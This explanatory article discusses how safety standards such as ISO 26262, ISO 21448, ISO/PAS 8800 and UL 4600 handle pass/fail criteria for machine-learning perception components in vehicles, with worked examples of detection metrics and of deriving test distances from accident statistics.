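# Pass/fail criteria for the safety of machine-learning components in vehicles

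## What does it mean for a learned component to pass a safety test?

Modern cars use machine learning to interpret what their cameras, radars and laser scanners record. Engineers collect labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes explicit rules for recognising a pedestrian or a traffic sign. When a car brakes or steers based on those outputs, the manufacturer has to show that the network is good enough. To do so, it needs a pass/fail criterion, which is a rule, fixed before a test, that defines which results count as a pass. International safety standards for road vehicles call for this kind of evidence, but they set no numerical threshold for a network to meet, and none is generally accepted.

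### A network that finds stop signs

ISO/PAS 8800 is a 2024 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through an example for the British standards body BSI. A car has a camera and a network that finds traffic signs, including stop signs. A first stage evens out the light in each video frame, removes noise and may reject unusable images. The network then draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each sign and classifies it by type. Further software combines these results with other information, and a decision stage determines whether the car should stop.

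An ML component is the network together with the processing directly around it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) draws the same boundary for an aircraft system that looks for "No Entry" signs on the ground. In that system, the processing after the network confirms a sign only when the network detects it in enough of twelve successive images. The component can therefore find nearly every sign even if the network misses some in single images, so the network's score can differ from the component's.

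Hawkins's example starts from about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. Developers train many candidate networks on one part of the data and choose among them using another part, which contains a fifth of the images of each type. The winner's score on that second part is poor evidence of safety because it is partly due to luck with those particular images. People outside the development team therefore assemble a third set, the verification data, for the test used as safety evidence. Researchers do not always keep these sets separate. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, a study of detectors for laser scanners (LiDAR), Patel and Jung (2026) report that they chose the cut-off values in their earlier conference paper using all of its frames and kept none back for testing.

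### Why a fixed network has a failure probability

Once a network is trained and no longer changed, it always produces the same output for the same image, so running a test image a thousand times yields no more information than running it once. It may therefore seem odd to speak of a probability of failure. Civil aviation has long avoided doing so for software. Pai explains that engineers there assign failure probabilities to hardware, which wears out and breaks at random, but control software errors through a rigorous development process.

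The randomness comes from the road. Nobody knows which image will reach the camera next, and some images are ones that the network gets wrong. Pai defines the failure probability as the total probability of those images:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network answers x wrongly and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network misses every stop sign more than half hidden by branches, and no others. If such signs make up 2% of the images with stop signs on a city's main roads, the network's failure probability on those images is 2%. In a leafy suburb the share may be 10%, and then the same network's failure probability is 10%.

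A network's failure rate depends on the environment in which it operates. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that for automated driving nobody can fully characterise how often each input occurs in the ODD. A tester who divides failures by test samples treats every sample as equally likely, so the result approximates the failure rate on the road only as far as the samples reflect the mix of situations there.

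### Counting the errors

A missed detection (or false negative) is a real stop sign that the network does not report. A false detection (false positive) is a reported stop sign where none exists. Hawkins treats both as safety problems, since a car that stops for no visible reason invites a rear-end collision. Take an invented test on 1,000 video frames, of which 100 show one stop sign each:

| | Sign reported | No sign reported | Total |
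|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign present | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No stop sign present | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real signs that the network finds, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 60 out of 70, or about 86%. Accuracy is the share of all frames with a right answer, here (60 + 890) / 1,000, or 95%. Accuracy is high even though the network misses 40% of the stop signs, because 900 of the 1,000 frames contain no sign. A network that never reported a sign would still be 90% accurate. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) warns that imbalanced data can hide a model's weaknesses in this way, and sets limits on recall and precision as well as accuracy.

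These counts depend on a rule for deciding whether a box is in the right place. The usual rule compares the network's box with one drawn by a human annotator and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. This ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels, one shifted sideways by 10 pixels, share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so their IoU is 0.6. A shift of 20 pixels lowers it to 0.33. Patel and Jung count a detected car as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5. Under that rule, a box shifted by 20 pixels is a false detection, and the sign also counts as missed if no other box fits it. A box around a real object that the annotators overlooked also counts as wrong, so labeling errors affect the network's score.

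Networks give every box a confidence score, and engineers choose the score below which the software discards a box. With a lower cut-off, the network finds more signs but also reports more false ones. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, the precision averaged over all levels of recall as the cut-off varies. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for the different types of object. In Hawkins's example, the network must reach an mAP of 0.90 for stop signs. This number is useful for comparing networks, but a car runs at one cut-off, and average precision alone does not show how many signs the network misses there.

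### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A car might drive past a stop sign because a memory chip corrupted the image, or because a programmer swapped two colour channels so that red signs reached the network as blue. These are faults, which are covered by ISO 26262, the standard on functional safety. The network might also miss the sign because a low sun washed out the picture, even though every chip and every line of code worked as built. This is a functional insufficiency, which is covered by ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) means the absence of unreasonable risk from such insufficiencies. The standard lists a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly among the typical causes of this risk, and names machine learning as a technology for which these causes are particularly relevant.

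The low sun is a triggering condition, meaning a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. A triggering condition may expose a limit of performance, as here, or a gap in the specification. ISO's 2021 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out. Performance limits and specification gaps are hard to tell apart in learned components, since training data largely take the place of a written specification. The testing company UL describes a network that fails to detect or misidentifies an animal on the road because its training set lacked that animal. UL classes this as a gap in the specification, though an engineer looking only at the test results would see poor performance.

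The line between functional insufficiencies and faults is also debatable. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because they need different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. A more basic weakness, which Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) identify in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, is that the definitions of triggering condition and functional insufficiency both rest on the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither standard defines. They propose defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and a hazard as a potential source of harm.

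Burton observes that established software methods catch errors such as division by zero but are poorly suited to finding the performance limits of a trained model. A low risk class under ISO 26262 does not establish that a component is safe either. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) presents case studies of perception weaknesses with critical safety implications in components rated QM, the class for which ISO 26262 requires ordinary quality management but no special safety measures.

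ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios, according to whether the system behaves safely in them and whether its developers know of them. For the stop-sign network, the four areas might contain the following:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Area 1: a clean sign in daylight | Area 4: a sign with an odd sticker that the network happens to recognise |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a sign in front of a low sun, which the network often misses | Area 3: a sign mirrored in a wet shop window, which nobody has thought of |

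Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) explain that finding a hazard moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and mitigating it moves it to Area 1. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, by the industry association ASAM, the manufacturer needs proof that the driving function is safe in known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown, unsafe ones. Test cases can directly address the first requirement, but nobody can write one in advance for the second, because a scenario that a tester can describe is no longer unknown. The second can only be tested by sampling, for example by driving long distances and counting unexpected scenarios.

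### From the vehicle to the test case

Safety engineers work downwards from the whole vehicle to the single test, and each level has a number of its own:

1. The acceptance criterion applies to the vehicle. ISO defines it as a criterion "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", and its 2021 draft gives the example of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics.
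2. The validation target applies to a test. It is the value that the test must reach to support the claim that the vehicle meets the acceptance criterion, for instance a distance to drive without a certain dangerous event.
3. The performance target applies to the component and limits its measured errors, such as the share of stop signs that it misses.
4. The pass/fail criterion applies to a test case. Hawkins lists it among the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800: every test case of an AI component "shall include pass/fail criteria".

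The least secure step is deriving the component's criterion from the vehicle's. Patel and Jung note that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance target" without defining it, and they take the limit for their own detector as given. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken the vehicle's criterion down into error rates for the component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this assumption does not hold for level 3 systems, which drive by themselves under limited conditions and hand back to a human on request. A network can therefore pass all its tests before anyone has shown how those tests relate to the accident rate.

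The term "acceptance criteria" also has more than one meaning. Burton uses it for the minimum probability that the ML system itself meets its guarantees, while Shahbeigi and colleagues use it for the threshold within a single requirement. Readers therefore need the context to know whether a number given as an acceptance criterion refers to accidents or video frames.

### The four parts of a complete criterion

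A pass/fail criterion needs a measurement, a threshold, a confidence level and a definition of the data. The claim that a network is "95% accurate" gives only the threshold.

Requiring a network to be "accurate" does not fix the measurement, because the word can mean several things. The network in the table of counts scores 95% if the tester counts correct frames and 60% if the tester counts the signs it found. Burton makes a similar complaint about the requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road". Somebody has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the network must still detect, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. One missed frame may do no harm where a long run of them would, and an average over all frames does not distinguish isolated misses from consecutive ones.

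The confidence level is how sure the tester must be that a good result is not luck. Suppose a network passes if it finds at least 95% of the stop signs in a test. With 20 independent signs, a network that finds only 90% in the long run would pass about 39% of the time. With 2,000 signs, it would almost never pass, so passing the larger test is much stronger evidence that a network finds more than 90% of signs.

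The test data must come from the ODD and must not include images used to build the network. The criterion must also state what counts as one trial. Patel and Jung stress that frames from one recording are not independent of each other. A thousand frames of a car approaching the same sign therefore amount to far fewer than a thousand trials, and the independent unit may have to be the whole recorded drive.

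Hawkins's requirement for the stop-sign network is more specific than "95% accurate". The network must correctly detect the sign in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign stands within 80 metres on the car's planned path. A tester could complete the requirement by adding that a bounding box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, that the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate must reach the threshold, and that the test data are a fixed set of drives from across the ODD, unseen by the developers, with each drive counted as one unit. Shahbeigi and colleagues' template for such requirements includes the metric, its limit, the number of inputs, the probability of failure, the confidence and the context. Their own requirement that lane-detection accuracy be at least 0.889 omits the confidence level, which they leave to later work.

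## What do the car safety standards require, and why do they set no threshold?

Four documents matter most for a learned component in a car: ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to trained models, and UL 4600 covers autonomous products, so developers usually have to work with several at once. None of the four sets a minimum detection rate for a network, but they differ in the evidence they require.

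| Document | What the developer must produce | Who chooses the number |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Proof of development methods as strict as the risk class demands, and a safety case | Nobody has to set an error rate for software |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | An acceptance criterion for the vehicle, a test strategy and an evaluation of the remaining risk | The developer chooses the criterion and the validation targets |
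| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements for the AI system, test cases with pass/fail criteria, and an assurance argument | The developer derives and justifies each value |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that addresses a prescribed set of topics | The developer sets and defends each value |

### ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways a function could go wrong and rate each hazard on three scales: how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction is dangerous, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Hazards below that range are classed as QM. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the procedure to weaknesses of neural networks in highly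 automated cars. It gives slow perception outputs the worst rating for controllability, because no driver could take over in time. It gives false obstacles a milder rating, because a driver might regain control.

The ASIL determines how rigorous development must be, including how strongly the standard recommends each method. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 software methods in the 2011 edition, including coding rules, inspections, ways of deriving test cases and measures of how much of the code the tests execute. The principle, as they describe it, is that adequate rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level. Developers don't have to measure an error rate to show this. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably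 safe for a stated use. The evidence includes records that trace each hazard through the requirements to the code, and the results of reviews and tests.

Some of these methods reveal little about a neural network. A single image is usually enough to run every line of its code, so a test suite can cover all of the code without showing whether the network recognises pedestrians.

Salay and Czarnecki conclude from ISO 26262's clause on unit testing that every failure on a test set is serious, at every ASIL. Programmers can correct ordinary code once a test exposes an error, so they can eliminate all errors on known inputs. A low but non-zero failure rate is acceptable only in hardware.

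Perception does not fit this scheme. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors from the safety consultancy exida, the engineering firm Eracons and the Technical University of Munich, gives the example of a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre along the road. Engineers can keep improving the system, but intensive testing will always find cases that violate the requirement. The implicit threshold for ordinary software is zero known errors. Learned components cannot meet that threshold, and ISO 26262 provides no other.

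The hazard analysis also does not add requirements missing from the developer's own description of the function. For example, Werling and colleagues note that the analysis will not produce a requirement about potholes if the description does not mention them.

### ISO 21448

Under ISO 21448, developers accept that some performance limits will remain and have to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. ISO's published table of contents puts the specification of acceptance criteria in the clause on hazards, before the clauses on test strategy, known scenarios and unknown scenarios. Developers who follow that order set a risk limit before they see any results. They then have to produce a verification and validation plan, the test results, and an evaluation of the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

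The developer chooses the limit as well. The draft's example of one accident per X kilometres leaves X open, and Annex C shows how to turn a chosen limit into a distance to drive. Werling and colleagues illustrate this freedom with a lane-keeping system. A driver could not correct a violent steering movement, so engineers cap the steering force, and the cap itself has to meet ASIL D. The car can still depart gently from its lane, but a driver can usually correct this, so such departures typically fall into class QM. The developer can use ISO 21448 and a suitable risk criterion to derive an acceptable rate for them, such as one failure per 1,000 hours, and demonstrate it in road tests. That figure is only an example, and another developer could defend a stricter or looser one.

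A failure rate set for the whole car does not determine how often the camera's network may fail to detect the lane markings, because the car may be able to use its map or the previous frames when detection fails briefly.

### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to the network itself. Parts of an AI system that do not use AI, such as a conventional pre-processing stage, stay under ISO 26262, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains. For the rest, the requirements that Hawkins lists take the developer through several steps:

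1. Define the input space, meaning the driving conditions and data formats that the AI system has to handle.
2. Write safety requirements for the AI system, and trace each one to a requirement handed down from the vehicle, to an assumption or critical scenario, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency.
3. Justify that these requirements are reasonable.
4. Specify the datasets and analyse their gaps.
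5. Test the components alone and then the integrated system.
6. Report to the vehicle's developers every requirement that the AI system fails, or meets in only part of the input space.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* adds that developers should derive requirements from weaknesses found during operation, so the set of requirements can grow after the car is on sale.

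The rule that every test case needs a pass/fail criterion allows almost any value. A criterion of detecting 60% of stop signs satisfies it as well as one of 99%. The safeguard against a lax value is the third step, the duty to justify the requirements, and the quality of that justification depends on the developer and the assessor. Hawkins, for example, wants the network to be at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. His test checks whether the mean average precision stays at 0.90 as a tool adds artificial haze to the images, and the chosen network maintains that precision up to a haze setting of 0.5. He does not relate that setting to what a human driver would see, so the result cannot show whether the network meets the human benchmark.

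According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, developers may also revise a requirement that the AI system cannot meet, provided that they feed the change back into the safety concept of the surrounding system. This is sensible if the car changes too, for example by driving more slowly in fog because the network detects objects only at shorter range. Without such a change, the developer has only lowered the requirement to a level the network can meet.

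ISO/PAS 8800 does discuss thresholds. The table of contents in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) lists a section on the role of quantitative targets and another on metrics, measurements and "threshold design", each about a page long, and an annex of typical performance metrics. ISO marks the annex as informative, so it contains no requirements. Unlike ISO 26262, the specification does not grade its methods by risk class (ASIL). In *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), the Volkswagen software company CARIAD criticizes the specification for not defining how an AI system should achieve a given ASIL. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) calls the specification "strictly non-prescriptive" about implementation and finds that it leaves open how to verify and quantify its requirements.

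### UL 4600

UL 4600 defines the topics a safety case must address, but it recommends no particular technology and sets no performance or pass/fail criteria for a safe product (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019, *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, updated after the standard came out in April 2020). Pavlitska and colleagues add that it identifies problems specific to neural networks, such as inputs manipulated by an attacker, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims.

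ISO 26262 and UL 4600 both require a safety case. Under ISO 26262, the developer argues largely that they followed the prescribed steps with enough rigour. Under UL 4600, a developer who claims that a detector misses few enough pedestrians has to explain why that number is low enough. An assessor can reject the explanation, but the standard gives no figure that the detector must meet.

Radlak and colleagues found the same gap outside ISO's standards, in VDE-AR-E 2842-61-2, a German framework for trustworthy autonomous systems. It defines neither acceptable levels of remaining risk nor target failure rates.

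### Revisions under way

All three ISO documents are due to be replaced, and work on the replacements was at an early stage in 2026. Experts normally write a working draft of an ISO text, which then goes through a committee stage and a ballot of national standards bodies before publication.

The revision of ISO 26262 is the furthest along. Comments on the second working drafts of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, on vocabulary, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*, on ASILs, closed on 3 March 2026. Work on revising the software part began on 21 October 2024, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute. The scope of the new Part 9 excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. This revision is therefore unlikely to set a threshold for how many pedestrians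 a fault-free network may miss.

Work on the second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to DIN. On 3 July 2026, ISO recorded it as a working draft that experts had begun to study. Its stated scope is to provide a "general argument framework and guidance", the same wording as in the 2022 edition.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full International Standard, and ISO has marked it for revision. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for two International Standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 2 is to apply to any AI technology, and later parts are to refine it for particular methods such as machine learning. ISO abandoned an earlier proposal, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, on 16 March 2026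 (stage 00.98). That proposal would have produced another publicly available specification.

### Why there is no number

ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 why it sets no threshold. Applications and their safety requirements vary widely and the technology is developing fast, so "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. The specification covers any AI method and any vehicle function, including an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance, for which a minimum detection rate would be meaningless. This variety rules out one number for all AI in cars, but not a number for a particular function such as pedestrian detection in emergency braking. The pace of development is a good reason not to prescribe network designs or training methods, which soon go out of date. It is a weaker reason not to limit the risk, since the number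 of deaths a society will tolerate does not depend on which network a car uses.

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can completely specify what a component should do and check each refinement against that specification. Salay and Czarnecki, following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, doubt that a complete specification is possible for human categories such as "pedestrian", which people understand partly through examples. A set of training images can't replace the specification, because it covers a finite number of cases and may not represent the rest.

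They also estimated what share of the recommended methods would still apply, counting the highly recommended ones double. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply. With a specification but a model that people cannot interpret, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do. They did not score the combination of both problems, which a pedestrian detector built on a neural network usually has.

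The lack of a complete definition of a pedestrian is a serious obstacle to proving a network correct, but a poor explanation for the missing threshold. Researchers routinely test networks against human labels without such a definition, though their results can be hard to compare. If one company's annotators label people who are nine-tenths hidden behind a parked van and another's ignore them, the same recall of 95% describes two different abilities. Traffic signs are far better specified than pedestrians, because British regulations define the country's road signs, and Hawkins uses those regulations to decide which signs belong in his data. Yet ISO/PAS 8800 gives no detection rate for signs either.

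ISO 26262 sets no threshold because its approach to software is to require a rigorous development process and the correction of known errors. Salay and Czarnecki kept this approach when they adapted the standard to machine learning. They write that the maximum acceptable error rate depends on the safety requirements and their Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), but they give no rate for any ASIL. The emphasis on process does not explain why ISO 21448 also lacks a threshold. That standard was written with performance limits in mind from the start, and developers who use it routinely work with rates for the whole vehicle, so its committee could have set a threshold.

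**An error that is harmless in one car can be fatal in another.** Werling and colleagues describe a car with a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, which brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In an invented test with 1,000 pedestrians, the camera misses none, the radar misses one and the laser scanner misses two. Adjusted for the test's limited size, their estimated probabilities of missing a pedestrian are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake for about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000.

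A car that had only the worst of the three sensors would miss about 3 pedestrians in 1,000, roughly 270 times as many as the car with all three, even though the sensor would get the same score in any component test. A threshold strict enough for the one-sensor car would be needlessly strict for the three-sensor car, and loosening it to suit the three-sensor car could lead to pedestrian deaths if the same threshold were applied to the one-sensor car.

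The size of the advantage depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for a first analysis because the three sensors work in different ways. But heavy rain can degrade several sensors together, and then the second and third protect the car less than the calculation suggests. This makes a common threshold even harder to set, because the right value would depend on which failures tend to coincide as well as on the number of sensors.

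The tolerable failure rate also depends on whether a driver is ready to intervene. One failure per 1,000 hours may be tolerable in the lane-keeping system because the driver is holding the wheel and can steer back into the lane. In a car that lets its occupant read a newspaper, nobody would be ready to make that correction.

This is the most convincing of the reasons, but it is an argument only against setting the same number for a component in every car. A committee could still publish separate values for a few common designs, or a single limit for the vehicle from which developers derive limits for its components.

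**An average can hide poor performance in specific conditions.** Kaushik Madala, a safety engineer interviewed in UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, points out that a pedestrian detector with 95% accuracy may be less accurate for some age groups or styles of clothing. Suppose a test contains 900 pedestrians in daylight and 100 at night. A network that detects 882 in daylight and 68 at night has found 950 of the 1,000, so it passes a 95% threshold despite missing almost a third of the pedestrians at night.

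Madala adds that engineers' assumptions can keep whole groups out of a test. In his experience, engineers tend to assume that pedestrians never cross a highway, although around 18% of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur on freeways and highways.

The remedy is to set thresholds for separate conditions, as Hawkins does. His network has to maintain a mean average precision of 0.90 across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscured signs and three of damaged signs. These make 1,728 combinations for a single type of sign, although some are impossible. An average can hide poor performance in some conditions, which is a reason to distrust a single overall figure rather than thresholds in general. But a committee setting separate thresholds would have much to decide, since it would need a list of conditions for every function, and a manufacturer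 whose cars never drive in snow would object to some of them.

### The derivation that each document leaves to another

The two strongest reasons for setting no threshold, vehicle design and driving conditions, suggest that developers should derive the component's threshold from the vehicle's limit, case by case. A standard could describe how to do that without fixing the result, but Werling and colleagues object that the existing standards don't describe how.

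Werling and colleagues argue that ISO/PAS 8800 starts from error rates that somebody has already derived for the component. Its introduction leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 leads to an ASIL, which is not an error rate. ISO 21448 does suggest breaking a quantitative criterion down to the component for level 3 and above, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about the method. It only mentions the techniques they consider essential: stochastic simulation, which runs many simulated drives with randomly drawn conditions, and sensitivity analysis, which shows which uncertainties affect the result most. A developer can therefore read all three documents without learning how to calculate the error-rate limit for the network.

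The gap matters less in cars with a supervising driver. Developers can cap the steering or braking force, leave milder errors for the driver to correct and test the remaining failure rate on the whole vehicle, as in the lane-keeping example, so they need no separate error rate for the network. At level 3 the driver is no longer immediately available to take over, so safety depends much more on every component that detects or reacts to a dangerous situation.

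Werling and colleagues have a stake in this, since their paper presents the framework BMW used to release its own level 3 system, but others describe the same gap. Madala calls it "still an open question" how to derive a model's acceptable performance from the criteria for the vehicle. Hawkins's example also supports the objection, perhaps unintentionally. He writes that an analysis in line with ISO 26262 determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, but he does not give that number or carry out the analysis. A few paragraphs later, after remarks on frame rates and braking distances, he states the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames, but a reader cannot recalculate that figure.

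The objection is limited, because ISO/PAS 8800 does offer guidance once the AI system has a target. It includes a workflow for deriving safety requirements for AI systems and a section on restricting how often insufficient outputs occur. It lacks a way to link the AI system's target to an accident rate. Adding a fixed detection rate to the standard would not provide that link, because nobody would know what accident rate would result.

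### Common requirements or a separate justification for each car?

Some engineers want requirements that apply to every learned component and become stricter with the ASIL. To develop such requirements, Salay and Czarnecki went through the software part of ISO 26262 clause by clause, keeping what fits machine learning, amending what fits partly and adding new rules. One new rule requires developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, or justify a less interpretable choice in the safety case. Another requires them to analyse test results to establish that a test passed or failed for the right reason.

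Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke of CARIAD propose something similar. They add three phases to the development cycle, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it, and define properties such as robustness and interpretability for the output of each phase. Developers test these properties with prescribed methods, and more effective methods allow the component to achieve a higher ASIL. Rating methods by their rigour comes from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard on which ISO 26262 builds. Gracić expects the scheme to ease certification and reduce ambiguity. Teams at Volkswagen already use it, and CARIAD quotes two of their members, who say that it helped them find gaps in the data selection and develop objective criteria for release. CARIAD belongs to the same group of companies, however, and offers no comparison with teams that worked without the scheme.

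Radlak and colleagues stay close to ISO 26262 because the industry has used it since 2011, machine-learning components have to work alongside conventional software that already follows it, and a separate standard would take years to negotiate and might contradict the existing ones. They assign each machine-learning activity to a document that ISO 26262 already requires, and explicitly leave pass/fail criteria out of their scope.

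These proposals standardise the work that developers do but set no common numerical threshold for the result. Two pedestrian detectors could both earn ASIL D under CARIAD's scheme while one missed 1% of pedestrians and the other 5%, unless the safety requirements for each car said otherwise. The approach therefore depends on the premise that better methods lead to fewer dangerous errors. The industry can draw on decades of experience with ordinary software, but the premise is largely untested for learned components. Radlak and colleagues note that Salay and others had earlier found about 70% of ISO 26262's unit-level techniques usable for machine learning, directly or with changes, but had not examined how well those techniques catch the new kinds of failure.

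ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 require each project to set and justify its own threshold. This makes sense because only someone who knows the whole design can tell how many misses it tolerates, as the car with three sensors shows. The drawback is that the company proposes the criterion its own product has to meet. An assessor can examine the company's reasoning but has no outside figure to compare its threshold with. Two manufacturers with similar cars may arrive at different thresholds, each with a plausible argument, and a supplier that sells the same network to both would have to meet two criteria.

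The two camps partly agree. Salay and Czarnecki accept that the tolerable error rate depends on the safety requirements for the particular system. Werling and colleagues, who calculate risk for each design, say they hope to contribute to a standardised approach. Both would benefit from a common method for deriving the tolerable error rate, even if the rate differed from car to car. They still disagree about what an ASIL should mean for a network. If evidence showed that the methods graded by ASIL reliably reduce the rate of dangerous misses, a common list of methods could provide much of the safety argument. Without such evidence, a developer who has followed every method on the list still has to measure how often the network fails and show that the car can tolerate that failure rate.

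## How does a limit on accidents become a road test with a pass or fail result?

Annex C of ISO 21448 contains a worked example for automatic emergency braking. The example derives, from national traffic statistics, the distance that the car must drive without braking unnecessarily. ISO marks the annex as informative, so developers may use another method.

### Four ways to justify a level of risk

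The developer first needs a reason to call some level of risk acceptable. ISO 21448 lists four rationales:

- **ALARP** (as low as reasonably practicable): developers reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- **MEM** (minimum endogenous mortality): a new technology may add only a small fraction to the natural death rate of the age group with the lowest rate.
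- **GAMAB** (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"): a new system must be at least as safe as a comparable existing one.
- **Positive risk balance**: the system must prevent more harm than it causes.

Putze and colleagues point out that the standard also permits qualitative criteria, although all four of its examples lead to numbers. Its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy do not require anyone to quantify risk.

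A number taken from accident statistics depends on whose accidents the developer counts. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* divides German accident figures by the distance driven each year, separately for society, for users of automated vehicles and for other road users. A single average would not reveal whether a car had reduced the risk to its occupants while increasing the risk to cyclists.

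All four rationales may tolerate too much risk, according to *Safetronic 2025* (2025), a conference preview from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. A limit of one death per billion hours that looks strict for one driver can still leave a substantial risk across a fleet. If 100,000 cars each use the system for 1,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 100 million hours, and a system exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of causing at least one death. With a million cars, the chance is 63%. The preview proposes a stricter rationale, "effectively no fleet incidents" (ENFLI), under which the manufacturer should expect no critical event in the whole fleet over the product's life. ENFLI counts violations of safety goals, weighted by how critical they are. In the simplest version, a violation at ASIL D counts fully, and each lower level counts a tenth as much as the one above.

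The weights usually need expert judgement, and Fraunhofer concedes that the method may be unusable where experts cannot provide it. ENFLI also ties the limit for each car to sales. A car model with a million sales would need a rate ten times lower than one with 100,000, although a pedestrian in front of either car has the same need for it to brake.

### From traffic statistics to a test distance

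The fullest public account of ISO's braking example comes from Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Their car sometimes brakes for an obstacle that does not exist, and the car behind may run into it. The calculation has five steps:

1. **Check that the behaviour matters.** Developers could ignore false braking if other drivers could generally control the situation or if nobody could be hurt. Neither is true of a rear-end collision.
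2. **Choose a benchmark.** ISO's example uses the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The system must not brake falsely more often than these collisions happen.
3. **Calculate the acceptable rate, A.** Suppose that a country's vehicles drive 500 billion km a year and have 500,000 rear-end collisions. That makes one collision per million km, so A is one false braking per million km. To be cautious, the developer uses a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, and may add a safety factor.
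4. **Choose a statistical model.** The example uses the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen one at a time, independently and at a constant average rate per kilometre. The chance of driving a distance d without an event is then e^(−A·d) for a system exactly at the limit.
5. **Calculate the distance.** The developer chooses a significance level α, the highest acceptable chance that a system at or above the limit passes by luck.

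Setting e^(−A·d) equal to α gives the required distance without an event:

d = −ln(α) / A

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3.0, so the car must drive 3.0 million km without false braking. If the developer decides beforehand to allow one false braking event, the chance that a car exactly at the limit passes becomes e^(−A·d) · (1 + A·d), and the required distance rises to 4.7 million km.

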